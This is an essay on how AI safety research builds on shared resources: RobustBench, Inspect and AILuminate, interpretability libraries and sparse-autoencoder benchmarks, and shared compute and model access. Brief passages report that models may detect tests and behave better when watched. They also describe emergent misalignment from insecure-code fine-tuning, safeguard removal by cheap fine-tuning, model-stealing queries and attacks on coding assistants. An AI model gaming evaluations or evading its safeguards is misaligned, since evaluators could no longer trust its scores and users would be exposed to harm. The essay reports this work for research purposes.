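The longest record of a safety problem with a common test comes from image recognition. An adversarial example is a picture that a classifier mislabels after an alteration so slight that a person would normally give it the same label as before. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly under every alteration within a fixed limit. Nobody can try every alteration, so researchers search for ones that cause errors. A weak search misses some and makes the model look more robust than it is.

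By 2020 there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness, and it was often unclear which defences worked. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard. Its organisers independently run the same four automated tests, together called AutoAttack, on every model. The tests have no settings for a defence's inventors to choose. An entry needs a public paper and normally a copy of the model. The organisers exclude some designs, such as networks that behave randomly, because these can defeat the tests without being much more robust.

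The standard tests can also miss weaknesses, so the software issues a warning when its result looks unreliable. Anyone can submit a stronger evaluation, and the leaderboard ranks each model by the lowest score anyone has found for it.

Several published defences scored poorly. One that had claimed 52.4% robust accuracy scored 18.5% on the standard tests and 7.4% after the organisers followed up a warning. Four others from 2019 and 2020 scored 1.35% or less, compared with zero for an ordinary network with no defence, although all four labelled about nine in ten unaltered pictures correctly.

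The checks have also changed the top of the leaderboard. A 2024 method called MeanSparse scored 75.28% on the standard tests, which would have been a record, but a test adapted to it lowered its score to 73.10%, just below the leader's.

The main leaderboard uses CIFAR-10, the dataset of small images also used in the ImageNet experiments, and allows each colour value to change by at most 8 steps out of 255. The table lists each year's best new entry on RobustBench as of April 2026.

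| Year | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Extra training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | None |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | Real |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | Real |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | Real |
| 2022 | 65.79% | 91.58% | Real |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million synthetic |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points in six years. The leaderboard records each network's size and whether it was trained on extra images, so we can estimate where the gain came from. A 2022 entry with the same network design and size as the 2018 entry, and no extra images, reached 58.04%. Better training methods therefore added 14 points, although accuracy on unaltered images fell by about two points.

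The other 16 points came with more pictures and larger networks. In a 2020 paper, one large network scored 57.14% without extra pictures and 65.87% with them. A smaller network by the same researchers scored 62.76% with extra pictures, about three points below the larger one. This split is rough, because some later methods were designed to use extra data.

Each further point of robust accuracy has taken more computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who hold the record, trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data to predict the effect of increasing each (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). They expect robust accuracy to level off near 90%. They estimate that matching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best GPUs. Their record took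 a little over 10²¹, about a billion times fewer.

In a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people also scored only about 90%, because about a tenth of the altered pictures no longer looked like the original object. The test therefore needs correcting before anyone can approach 100%. The researchers recommend better algorithms and network designs, and attacks that produce only valid pictures.

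The record-holders built on one another's work. Bartoldson and colleagues followed the training procedure of a leading 2023 entry and found settings that reached the same robustness with 20% less computation. MeanSparse then added one step to their finished model. RobustBench also offers more than 80 robust models that a researcher can load with two lines of code, and other groups have used them to test new attacks and study how robust networks behave.

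The newest scores on the leaderboard date from 2024, and we can't tell whether progress has stopped or people have stopped submitting. Progress is less impressive on CIFAR-100, which is harder because it has 100 categories instead of ten. The best CIFAR-100 score on RobustBench is 42.66%, from 2023. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones and finds that robust models are still substantially less accurate on unaltered images, especially on CIFAR-100, though the gap has shrunk. Croce and colleagues also warn that a good score does not make a model safe to deploy, because real attackers need not respect the benchmark's limits on alterations.

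The format spread to language models. Five of the eight people who wrote the RobustBench paper later helped create JailbreakBench, one of the benchmarks in Chu and colleagues' study.

### Evaluation suites that several organisations use

Shared testing software can prevent much of the repair work that research teams would otherwise do separately. In May 2024 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, a free toolkit for building tests of AI models, running them and recording the results. According to the institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, and a companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. When a model provider changes its commands, Inspect's maintainers can fix the problem once for all the tests that use the toolkit, as long as somebody keeps maintaining it.

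Inspect has changed how at least two other evaluation groups work. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, had already run tens of thousands of test samples on its own software. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* reports that the group switched after a three-month trial, partly to avoid duplicating effort, and that Inspect had features that would have taken the group months to build. METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, built its own cloud platform on top of Inspect and contributes code to it.

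These are good examples of reuse, but they come from organisations that favour Inspect. AISI also mentions other governments as users but doesn't name any company that develops leading models. Reinforcement learning researchers found with Gym that sharing software doesn't guarantee comparable scores.

MLCommons launched AILuminate, a standardised safety test, in December 2024. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) presents it as an industry standard for assessing AI products, developed through an open process. It covers twelve categories of hazard and has about 24,000 prompts per language. MLCommons publishes half of them for practice and keeps the other half private for the official test, so developers cannot train a model on the exact questions. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reports that developers also could not use the program that grades the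 answers. Outsiders cannot fully reproduce an official result because the prompts are private.

MLCommons has since reused AILuminate's grading rules in a benchmark that compares a model's safety under ordinary prompts with its safety under jailbreak attempts. MLCommons also reports that two international standards for testing AI systems cite its benchmarks as examples. It does not say which benchmarks, and it also runs well-known tests of computing speed, so the citations may have nothing to do with safety. The published accounts do not show that AILuminate has led developers to make safer models.

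Some language models can detect that they are being tested, a problem that did not arise in shared tests of image classifiers. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would score higher without being any safer in use. A newer model might then beat an older one on identical questions only because it is better at detecting tests. Keeping the questions private does not solve this, since a model may recognise the style of a question it has never seen.

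### Grading the record

| Criterion | Image robustness | Language-model safety |
|---|---|---|
| Later papers reuse the benchmark | Strong | Partial |
| Methods improve at equal capability | Moderate | Little evidence |
| Gains survive outside checks | Strong since 2020 | Weak |

Language-model safety gets a partial grade for reuse because of Inspect and a few widely cited benchmarks. Effort still seems scattered, as Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Nobody seems to have counted how many later papers ran each one. The grade for equal capability is low because published comparisons mostly rank different models, and there is no equivalent of the 14-point gain on one network design. Individual papers may contain such evidence, but it is hard to combine without a common record.

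Outside checks are the easiest of the three to improve. RobustBench exposed failed defences by collecting the models and running the same tests on each one. A jailbreak leaderboard could do the same for defences on open-weight models, but new attacks would quickly make its tests outdated. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of safety benchmarks cover only risks that their makers defined in advance, so even a well-checked gain might not hold against an unfamiliar attack.

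Doing better on all three would still not imply increasing returns. Image robustness has the best record of cumulative work in safety research. Its leading score rose by about 22 points between 2018 and 2020, but by only 8 in the next four years, even with hundreds of millions of extra images.

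## Open interpretability tools and who uses them

A robustness score measures how often a network fails without explaining the failures. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by working out the procedure it learned in training. A language model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, which a series of layers then changes. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. They look for activations that represent something recognisable, such as who is doing what in a sentence, and then alter them to see whether the output changes as expected. Safety researchers hope this will let them check a model's reasons when its answers alone could mislead them.

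### Reading and changing activations

A program that runs a model normally discards the activations as soon as it has used them. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe how researchers who wanted to study activations copied and altered the model's code, or attached small functions called hooks to its layers. Each group did this in its own way, and the code was hard for others to read. Anthropic had a better internal tool, Garcon. Neel Nanda, who had worked on interpretability there, writes in the TransformerLens documentation that after he left he grew "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". He released the library in 2022 and modelled its main features on Garcon's.

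In a standard exercise with the library, a researcher looks for where GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of GPT-2, stores the difference between two prompts. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right ending. The researcher can save the activations from the second prompt and put one of them into the model's run on the first.

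```
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("gpt2", device="cpu")

first = "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to"
second = "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to"
place = "blocks.3.hook_resid_pre"

_, saved = model.run_with_cache(second)

def replace(activation, hook):
    activation[:, -5] = saved[place][:, -5]
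    return activation

scores = model.run_with_hooks(first, fwd_hooks=[(place, replace)])[0, -1]
print(scores[model.to_single_token(" Mary")]
      - scores[model.to_single_token(" John")])
```

The call to `run_with_cache` runs the model on the second sentence and keeps every activation. The `replace` function then swaps one activation in the first sentence, at the fifth word from the end, just before the fourth layer. The last command prints how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John". This number is positive without the swap and turns negative if the replaced activation carried the information about the second name.

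A complete map takes 168 such runs, one for each of the 12 layers at each of the 14 words (counting the comma). In GPT-2 Small, replacing the activation for the second name in an early layer reverses the model's preference, but replacing it in one of the last layers does little, because the middle layers have already moved the information to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction.

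An early version of TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* offered just over 40 models. TransformerLens can now load more than 9,000, from over 50 architecture families. Most of these must be modified copies of a few popular models, so the number of families is the better measure of how much work the library saves.

NNsight does a similar job for any PyTorch model, including a researcher's own design, and can also run experiments on a shared server that hosts larger models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example in which replacing a model's activation for "Louvre" with its activation for "Colosseum" made the model place the Louvre in Rome. They also timed several such libraries on models with up to 70 billion parameters and found little difference in speed. The libraries mainly save programming time, and most of that is a one-time saving for each researcher.

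### Sparse autoencoders and what they cost

A single number in an activation rarely corresponds to one recognisable concept. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rewrite the activation as a combination of a few items from a long list. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic version:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here *x* is the activation, *h* is the list of latents, and *x̂* is the reconstruction of *x* from them. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training adjusts the *W* and *b* parameters to minimise the loss. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the total size of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero.

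An autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B might turn 2,304 numbers into 65,536 latents, with 20 to 200 active at a time. Ideally each latent stands for one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The method needs no labeled text, so it can find concepts that researchers had not thought to look for.

An autoencoder of this size has about 300 million parameters, and a full study needs one for each part of the model. Google DeepMind trained more than 400 for its Gemma 2 models and released them in August 2024 as Gemma Scope. The company estimated that this took about 15% as much computing as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and it stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Anyone can download the autoencoders, which few universities could have paid to produce.

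SAELens is a library for training autoencoders and loading ones that other people have trained. Neuronpedia is a website where researchers can look up a latent without running anything. It shows the text on which the latent is most active and a short description written by a language model.

In May 2025 Anthropic released code for tracing circuits, the chains of latents through which a model gets from a prompt to an answer. Participants in its fellowship programme wrote the code, and Neuronpedia displays the resulting diagrams. For Gemma 2 2B the code used existing components from Gemma Scope, so the participants did not have to train their own.

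### Evidence about users

Nobody seems to have published yearly counts of the papers that use each tool, those papers' first-time authors, or the hours saved. The TransformerLens documentation has a gallery of eight pieces of research that used the library, most of them from 2023. Nanda, who created the library, is an author of five. The gallery is therefore evidence of how the library helped him and his collaborators, but provides little evidence of how it helped anyone else.

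Most of the remaining evidence is testimony. Nanda writes that many important problems need only a small model and an online notebook, and that they usually remain unsolved because too few people work in the field. If he is right, newcomers would not yet be crowding one another out. But he built TransformerLens to bring people in, so he is hardly neutral. ARENA, a free online course, teaches interpretability through TransformerLens exercises, but enrolment figures would not show how many students went on to do research.

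Besides the eight papers, the TransformerLens gallery lists users' projects, including Joseph Bloom's study of a network that learned to play simple games. Bloom later started SAELens, and the suggested citation for TransformerLens now names him alongside Nanda. He also helped to build SAEBench, a set of tests for autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues did the SAEBench work in MATS, a training programme for new AI safety researchers. Four of the fifteen authors, including the two who led the project, list themselves as independent. As well as free tools, the project had a grant, donated computing and supervisors from leading companies.

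The one systematic survey covers which models researchers study. The published version of *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) reports that this survey of machine learning papers found a growing gap in research on the internals of very large models. A free library does not supply the hardware these models need.

### What three benchmarks found

By 2024 researchers were competing to improve the autoencoders themselves. Karvonen and colleagues list ten new designs from that year. The designers mostly tried to improve reconstruction at a given number of active latents, which is easy to measure but is not what users ultimately want.

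Training an autoencoder to keep few latents active can make the latents harder to understand. Suppose one latent represents "mammal" and another represents "pig", so a passage about pigs activates both. Training can reduce the number of active latents by turning the first into "mammal, except pigs". Anyone who used that latent to find text about mammals would then miss passages about pigs. Researchers call this feature absorption.

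SAEBench measures absorption and seven other properties, including how well an autoencoder isolates a known concept and how well it can remove one without damaging others. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on the same data. Autoencoders that reconstructed activations better did not reliably do better on the other tests. A design called Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, reconstructed activations slightly worse than some rivals but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual numbers of active latents. Its advantage grew with the size of the autoencoder, while most other designs became worse at separating concepts. On one of the main tests, the advantage did not appear in a much smaller model, so it may depend on how well the model represents the concepts.

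SAEBench mostly compares autoencoders with one another. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares them with simpler methods on 500 concepts, using Gemma Scope's autoencoders and Neuronpedia's descriptions. It tests whether each method can detect a concept in a passage and whether it can steer the model, for instance by making it mention the Golden Gate Bridge while still answering a question. A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance and for fluency. AxBench combines the ratings with a harmonic mean, so one low rating reduces the score more than it would in an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5 give 1.0 instead of 1.5.

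| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method trained on labelled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

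The difference in means is the average activation on text with the concept minus the average on text without it. It needs labelled examples, but Wu and colleagues used only 144 per concept, which cost less than one cent to generate. The autoencoders therefore seem like poor value for anyone who already knows which concept to look for.

The detection result depends as much on Neuronpedia's descriptions as on the autoencoders. When Wu and colleagues chose a latent using the labelled examples instead of its description, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that automatic descriptions often capture a particular word and miss the broader idea. Counting words scored 0.914, which suggests the synthetic passages were easy to sort. Neither point makes the steering result look better, because choosing a better detector did not improve steering at all.

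In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test of whether a method had found where a model represents something. They took the part of the activation that the method had identified, replaced it with the same part from another prompt, and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for Gemma 2 2B, averaged over its layers.

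| What the method had to find | Direction learned from labelled examples | Plain activation numbers | Autoencoder latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The continent of a city | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| The country of a city | 57 | 53 | 49 | 49 |
| The answer to a school science question | 88 | 82 | 70 | 63 |

The method in the first column had an advantage because it learned from examples of what it had to find. The second and third columns are a fairer comparison, since both use the same procedure to select useful numbers or latents, and there the autoencoder did no better than the plain activations. But the averages exaggerate some of the differences. On the science questions, the best single layer gave 99% for plain numbers, 89% for latents and 100% for the whole activation.

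In March 2025 the Google DeepMind team that had made Gemma Scope announced that it would give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. Its post, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, describes an attempt to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations did better than the autoencoders, even on kinds of request not seen in training. Training the autoencoders on chat text closed only about half of the gap. Nanda leads the team and had helped supervise SAEBench, so the criticism came from people who had worked extensively on the method. They still thought autoencoders useful for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for, a use that AxBench and MIB did not test. In December 2025 the team released Gemma Scope 2 for the newer Gemma 3 models.

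### Whether the gains compound

Later work clearly reuses earlier work. All three benchmarks tested Gemma Scope's autoencoders, and AxBench also depended on Neuronpedia. *CE-Bench* (2025), another benchmark for autoencoders, draws on SAEBench, AxBench and Gemma Scope. The best evidence that this reuse makes research more productive comes from the search for circuits.

The exact method of finding a circuit tests each connection between a model's components in a separate run, and GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 connections. In 2023 Nanda proposed attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every connection from a handful of runs. Mueller and colleagues measured how far the behaviour of the resulting circuits departs from that of the whole model, with 0 as the ideal. For the Mary and John task on GPT-2 Small, random circuits scored 0.75, the exact method 0.02 and the best estimates 0.03.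 On a larger model, where the exact method was too slow to run on many examples, the estimates did far better than the exact method. In the fixed-cost model, attribution patching lowers *v*, the cost of each further result, and so allows returns to keep rising.

The benchmarks also let researchers improve on one another's methods using the same model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest on MIB held about seven months after the benchmark's release. On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a new method raised the share of correct predictions from 75% to 84% for a city's continent, from 58% to 70% for its country and from 63% to 72% for its language. Other entrants improved the search for circuits by combining several estimates or by discarding connections whose estimated effect changed from sample to sample.

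Only four teams entered the contest. One included two of the organisers, and two others shared most of their members. The entrants improved on the best earlier scores, but the contest is weak evidence that a common benchmark draws newcomers into the field. Arad and colleagues also caution that some of the more flexible methods can find a pattern that the model does not use.

Autoencoder results on AxBench have improved too. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov reported in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) that choosing latents by their effect on the model's output made steering two to three times as effective. That gain would raise autoencoders' AxBench average from 0.165 to between 0.33 and 0.50, which is above the score for difference in means but below ReFT-r1's 0.543 and well below the 0.894 for prompting the model. *Steering LLMs?* (2026)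 argues that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. It uses AxBench's ratings on Gemma 2 9B, with material from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and publishes all the text that the steered models generated.

By 2026, researchers were also questioning the tests used to compare sparse autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders with partly random components did nearly as well on common measures as fully trained ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines the reliability of the benchmarks as a whole. If random components can score well, some earlier gains in scores may be weak evidence that one design is better than another.

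### Did the tools narrow the field or correct it?

Free tools may have drawn too many people to a single method. The ten designs of 2024 are consistent with this, and so is the choice of models. Wu and colleagues preferred models that already had pretrained autoencoders, to save on training, so even the critics mostly studied Gemma. MIB has no autoencoder results for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, although it tested other methods on that model. A researcher who wanted to know whether the findings held for a different model family would have had to train new autoencoders, which Gemma Scope had made unnecessary for Gemma.

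The other interpretation is that the same tools helped researchers find the method's limits quickly. AxBench appeared five months after Gemma Scope, and DeepMind changed its priorities two months after that. In image robustness, by comparison, researchers had written more than 3,000 papers before RobustBench applied a common test to the defences. Without Gemma Scope, a university group could have tested a few autoencoders it had trained itself, but critics could have blamed the result on poor training. They could not make that objection to tests of autoencoders that DeepMind had trained at great expense.

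The dates support the second interpretation but don't refute the first. Researchers could have compared a single autoencoder with a difference in means before 2024, since both methods already existed and the comparison takes little compute. Many instead compared each new autoencoder with the previous one. Shared tools made a broad and convincing test practical, but researchers still had to decide to run it.

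The resources also differ in how much they depend on autoencoders. If autoencoders lose favour, much of the work in Gemma Scope and SAELens will lose its value, but TransformerLens and NNsight will still be useful because the simpler methods that beat autoencoders also start with a model's activations.

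## Shared compute and model access for academic safety research

Interpretability libraries are free, but running the largest models takes more GPUs than most university groups can buy. To study these models, groups have to use someone else's hardware or, if the weights are not public, persuade the company that owns them to grant access.

### Why facilities ration compute

Unlike a file, compute is a rival good. If a facility doubles its users without buying machines, each user gets half as much compute on average, and doubling its machines only doubles the hours it can lend.

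Facilities therefore have to decide how much computing each applicant gets. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the main US programme for lending AI computing to researchers, sets no upper limit on requests. According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a good proposal that needs more than a machine can spare is given part of the requested amount or moved to another machine. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) scales down CPU requests according to their size and the application's score. It also measures GPU use in units that reflect each GPU's performance, so an hour on a fast GPU uses more of a team's allocation than an hour on a slow one.

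Sharing still saves some compute because few researchers keep a machine busy all day. For example, a model might occupy five GPUs while each researcher runs experiments on it only 5% of the time.

| Researchers | GPUs if each loads a copy | GPUs if they share copies | Shared GPUs per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 100 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 200 | 10 | 0.25 |
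| 200 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.25 |

Up to 20 researchers can share one copy, and each one who joins reduces the number of GPUs needed per researcher. The twenty-first needs a second copy, so the number never falls below 0.25 GPUs per researcher. Real users tend to work at the same times of day and before the same deadlines, so a facility needs spare capacity and would save less than this.

### One loaded model for many users

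The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University in Boston, applies this idea to interpretability. It keeps its models loaded and runs many people's experiments on the same copy of each model. On an ordinary university cluster, each researcher reserves GPUs, loads the model, runs an experiment and gives the GPUs back.

Researchers write their experiments with the NNsight library. This one, shortened from an example by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, turns up three neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which then completes "The truth is the" with "lie":

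```
with lm.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    out = lm.output.save()
```

NNsight records these lines as an intervention graph instead of running them immediately. The graph is a list of operations with links showing which values each operation reads from the model and which it writes back. Setting `remote=True` sends the graph to NDIF as a small text file. The server runs the model, inserts the researcher's operations at the right points and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. An experiment cannot use a later layer's output to change an earlier layer in the same pass, because each would then depend on the other.

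The graph also makes sharing a model safe. Anthropic's internal tool, Garcon, let researchers run any code inside the model, so one person's code could have disturbed another's experiment. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that every Garcon user therefore needed a separate copy of the model. NDIF accepts only graphs, and an experiment that edits weights changes only a copy of them, so the shared model stays the same.

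Loading a model can take much longer than running an experiment on it. In tests on four H100 GPUs, Llama 3.1 8B took about six seconds to load and a third of a second to run a standard experiment, which swapped activations between prompts in a batch of 32. Loading time grew almost in proportion to model size on an ordinary cluster but was negligible on NDIF. Sending the experiment to NDIF over the network added a roughly constant delay, so NDIF was faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more. However, a researcher who runs hundreds of experiments in one sitting loads the model only once, so NDIF would save much less time per experiment than it did in these tests.

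Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared NDIF with Petals, which spreads a model across volunteers' computers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction, but NDIF was much faster for experiments that changed activations, because Petals has to send the activations to the researcher's computer and back.

To estimate the need for such a service, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest open model each one studied. Among papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40% on the MMLU exam, where guessing scores 25%. Better open models were available, so they suspect that engineering and hardware obstacles kept researchers from using them. Some researchers may have preferred small models because they are simpler to explain. The papers also came from a single review, which may not represent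 the field.

### What the European pilot found

NDIF at first accepted only researchers with a US affiliation, but its software is free for others to copy. Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany used the software to build a European version, which it tested for six weeks in May and June 2025. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 29 researchers applied and the university chose 16, from seven countries.

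The server had eight GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each. A 70-billion-parameter model took five, an 8-billion-parameter model took two, and GPT-2 Small took the last. GPT-2 Small's weights need only about half a gigabyte, but it occupied a whole GPU because the software could not put two models on one. Sharing one model among many users saves a lot, but hosting several little-used models can cancel much of that saving.

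The server received few requests in mid-May but more than 700 on one day in late June, towards the end of the project, when it sometimes froze. Some users waited up to 30 minutes to download activations. The university plans to introduce quotas or bookable time slots as the service grows. It also tried the software on a conventional supercomputer and found that the fixed time limits on jobs don't suit a service that has to keep its models loaded.

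About half of the users who gave feedback thought the service had saved them 10% to 30% of their time, a third estimated 30% to 50%, and one estimated more than 50%. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few people responded, and these proportions would fit a group as small as six. Nobody independently measured the time saved, and the users had volunteered because they wanted the service.

The users mostly worked on GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter model, and only occasionally on the largest one. Many could have run GPT-2 on a laptop. Six weeks may have been too short to move on to bigger models, but their choice suggests that lack of hardware is only part of the reason interpretability papers study small models.

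### Public and charitable clusters

NDIF suits people who want to run experiments on a trained model. Those who want to train models, or use their own software throughout, need temporary access to dedicated GPUs, which several programmes provide.

| Programme | Computing | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, United States | About 1,360 H100 GPUs and many older ones in January 2026, shared with other sciences | Researchers and teachers at US-based institutions |
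| Center for AI Safety cluster | 256 A100 GPUs when it opened in 2023 | AI safety researchers |
| AI Research Resource, Britain | 5,448 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips in Bristol and over 1,000 Intel GPUs in Cambridge in 2025 | Researchers and smaller companies in Britain |
| The Alignment Project, run by Britain's AI Security Institute | Cloud computing credits alongside grants of up to £1 million | Alignment researchers in Britain and abroad |

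The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, offers free use of its compute cluster only for AI safety research, so these projects do not have to compete for time with work in fields such as climate modelling or drug design. The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million from several governments, companies and charities. It funds researchers as well as compute, which helps groups that could not otherwise afford to hire someone to use the GPUs.

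The NAIRR pilot, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched in January 2024, is the best documented of the four. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains the application process. Applicants submit a proposal of up to three pages, at least two reviewers judge it, and a committee with a member from each provider matches successful applicants to machines. A decision can take three months, and setting up an account takes another one to three weeks. Teams then have a year to use their computing time and must make their results public. People who only want to test a machine can apply for a short project and hear back within two weeks.

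The NAIRR Pilot used to give safety a larger place. An early call gave priority to work on making models less vulnerable to attack and ensuring that they obey safety guarantees. By January 2026, interpretability, security and trust shared one of six focus areas with scientific discovery. Safety projects still get computing time, however. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used the programme to show that attackers could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code into programs that looked normal. NDIF, another shared facility, also runs on a NAIRR machine.

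NSF counted more than 800 research projects by September 2026, when it turned the pilot into a longer-term programme. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) describes NSF's award of $35 million over five years for a centre to run it. That is $7 million a year, about what the American data centre of the Protein Data Bank receives. The money pays for a website, user support, training and coordination between the organisations that own the machines. Congress has still not written the programme into law. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that senators from both parties reintroduced a bill to do so this year.

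The computing depends on partners who can withdraw it. In January 2026 the offers from Amazon, Google and Nvidia's cloud service were paused. Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) promises a million hours on H100 GPUs, equivalent to running about 114 of them for a year. In August 2026 NSF announced $100 million for up to ten regional hubs, but its share pays mainly for coordination and training. States, universities, companies and charities are to help supply the machines.

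Clusters also age, whereas a dataset from 1988 is as easy to copy as ever. In 2024, *The NAIRR Pilot*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, estimated the pilot's initial capacity at about 5,000 H100 equivalents. However, 87.5% of that came from Summit, a supercomputer due to close within months. Without Summit, the pilot would have had about 625. A funder who stops paying for clusters soon has none to lend, so the cost recurs for as long as the field needs them.

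### The gap between universities and companies

Most measurements of the gap are a few years old, and company spending has risen steeply since. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (*Science*, 2023) that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. In an earlier study, Ahmed and Wahed found that large companies and elite universities had increased their share of papers at major AI conferences since deep learning took off in 2012, while the share from middle-ranking universities had fallen. They attributed this to the cost of computing, but companies were also hiring many of the best academics, whose later papers then counted toward the companies' share.

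*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions about their access to computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction at three out of five or lower, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The sample is small, and people who feel short of GPUs may be more likely to answer such a survey. Hardware counts also suggest that academics are short of computing. CSET noted that Meta alone planned to buy 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, 70 times the capacity CSET had estimated for the whole NAIRR pilot.

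NSF does not expect to close the gap. In January 2026, Ellen Zegura, who runs its computer science division, said the agency would be "priced out" of the most powerful machines, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*. She wants many researchers to have access to slightly less powerful machines, close enough to the top that ideas that work on them can be scaled up.

Her approach suits questions whose answers carry over from small models to large ones, such as whether a new training method makes a model easier to jailbreak. It is less suited to studying abilities that only the strongest models have, and many of those models are closed.

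### Levels of access to closed models

For their 2023 report, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager reviewed published safety research and interviewed researchers about the access they needed. They found that insufficient access often limited research, but that needs varied greatly between fields. They suggested that companies offer each project the least access it requires. Their taxonomy of access is more detailed, but four levels cover most cases.

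| Level | What the researcher can do | Research it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Query only | Send text and read the answers, sometimes with their probabilities | Testing refusals, jailbreaks and flattery |
| Fine-tuning | Continue the training on the company's servers | Testing whether new training data undoes safe behaviour |
| Internal activations | Read and change the model's intermediate numbers | Finding what makes a model refuse, or whether it represents a claim as false |
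| Weights | Copy, alter and rerun the whole model | All of the above, plus experiments that the company did not foresee |

Fine-tuning has produced results that queries could not. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and his colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming. The team saw the same effect in open models, whose internals other groups could then examine to look for the cause.

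The companies' programmes for outside researchers mostly stay at the first level of access. OpenAI has offered academics up to $1,000 of credit for using its models, and Anthropic gives free credit for safety and alignment research. The NAIRR pilot lists both companies as partners, again for running models, not inspecting them. Credits lower the price of queries that anyone could buy, so they help researchers with little money but do not permit new kinds of experiment. Activations from the leading closed models are generally available only to the companies' own staff and a few invited partners.

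### Why companies limit access, and the replies

Companies worry that outsiders could steal a model or remove its safeguards, and researchers have shown that both are possible to some degree. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and his colleagues sent carefully chosen queries to two small OpenAI models and recovered each one's entire final layer for less than $20. The affected companies then restricted the features that made this possible. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and his colleagues removed many of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents.

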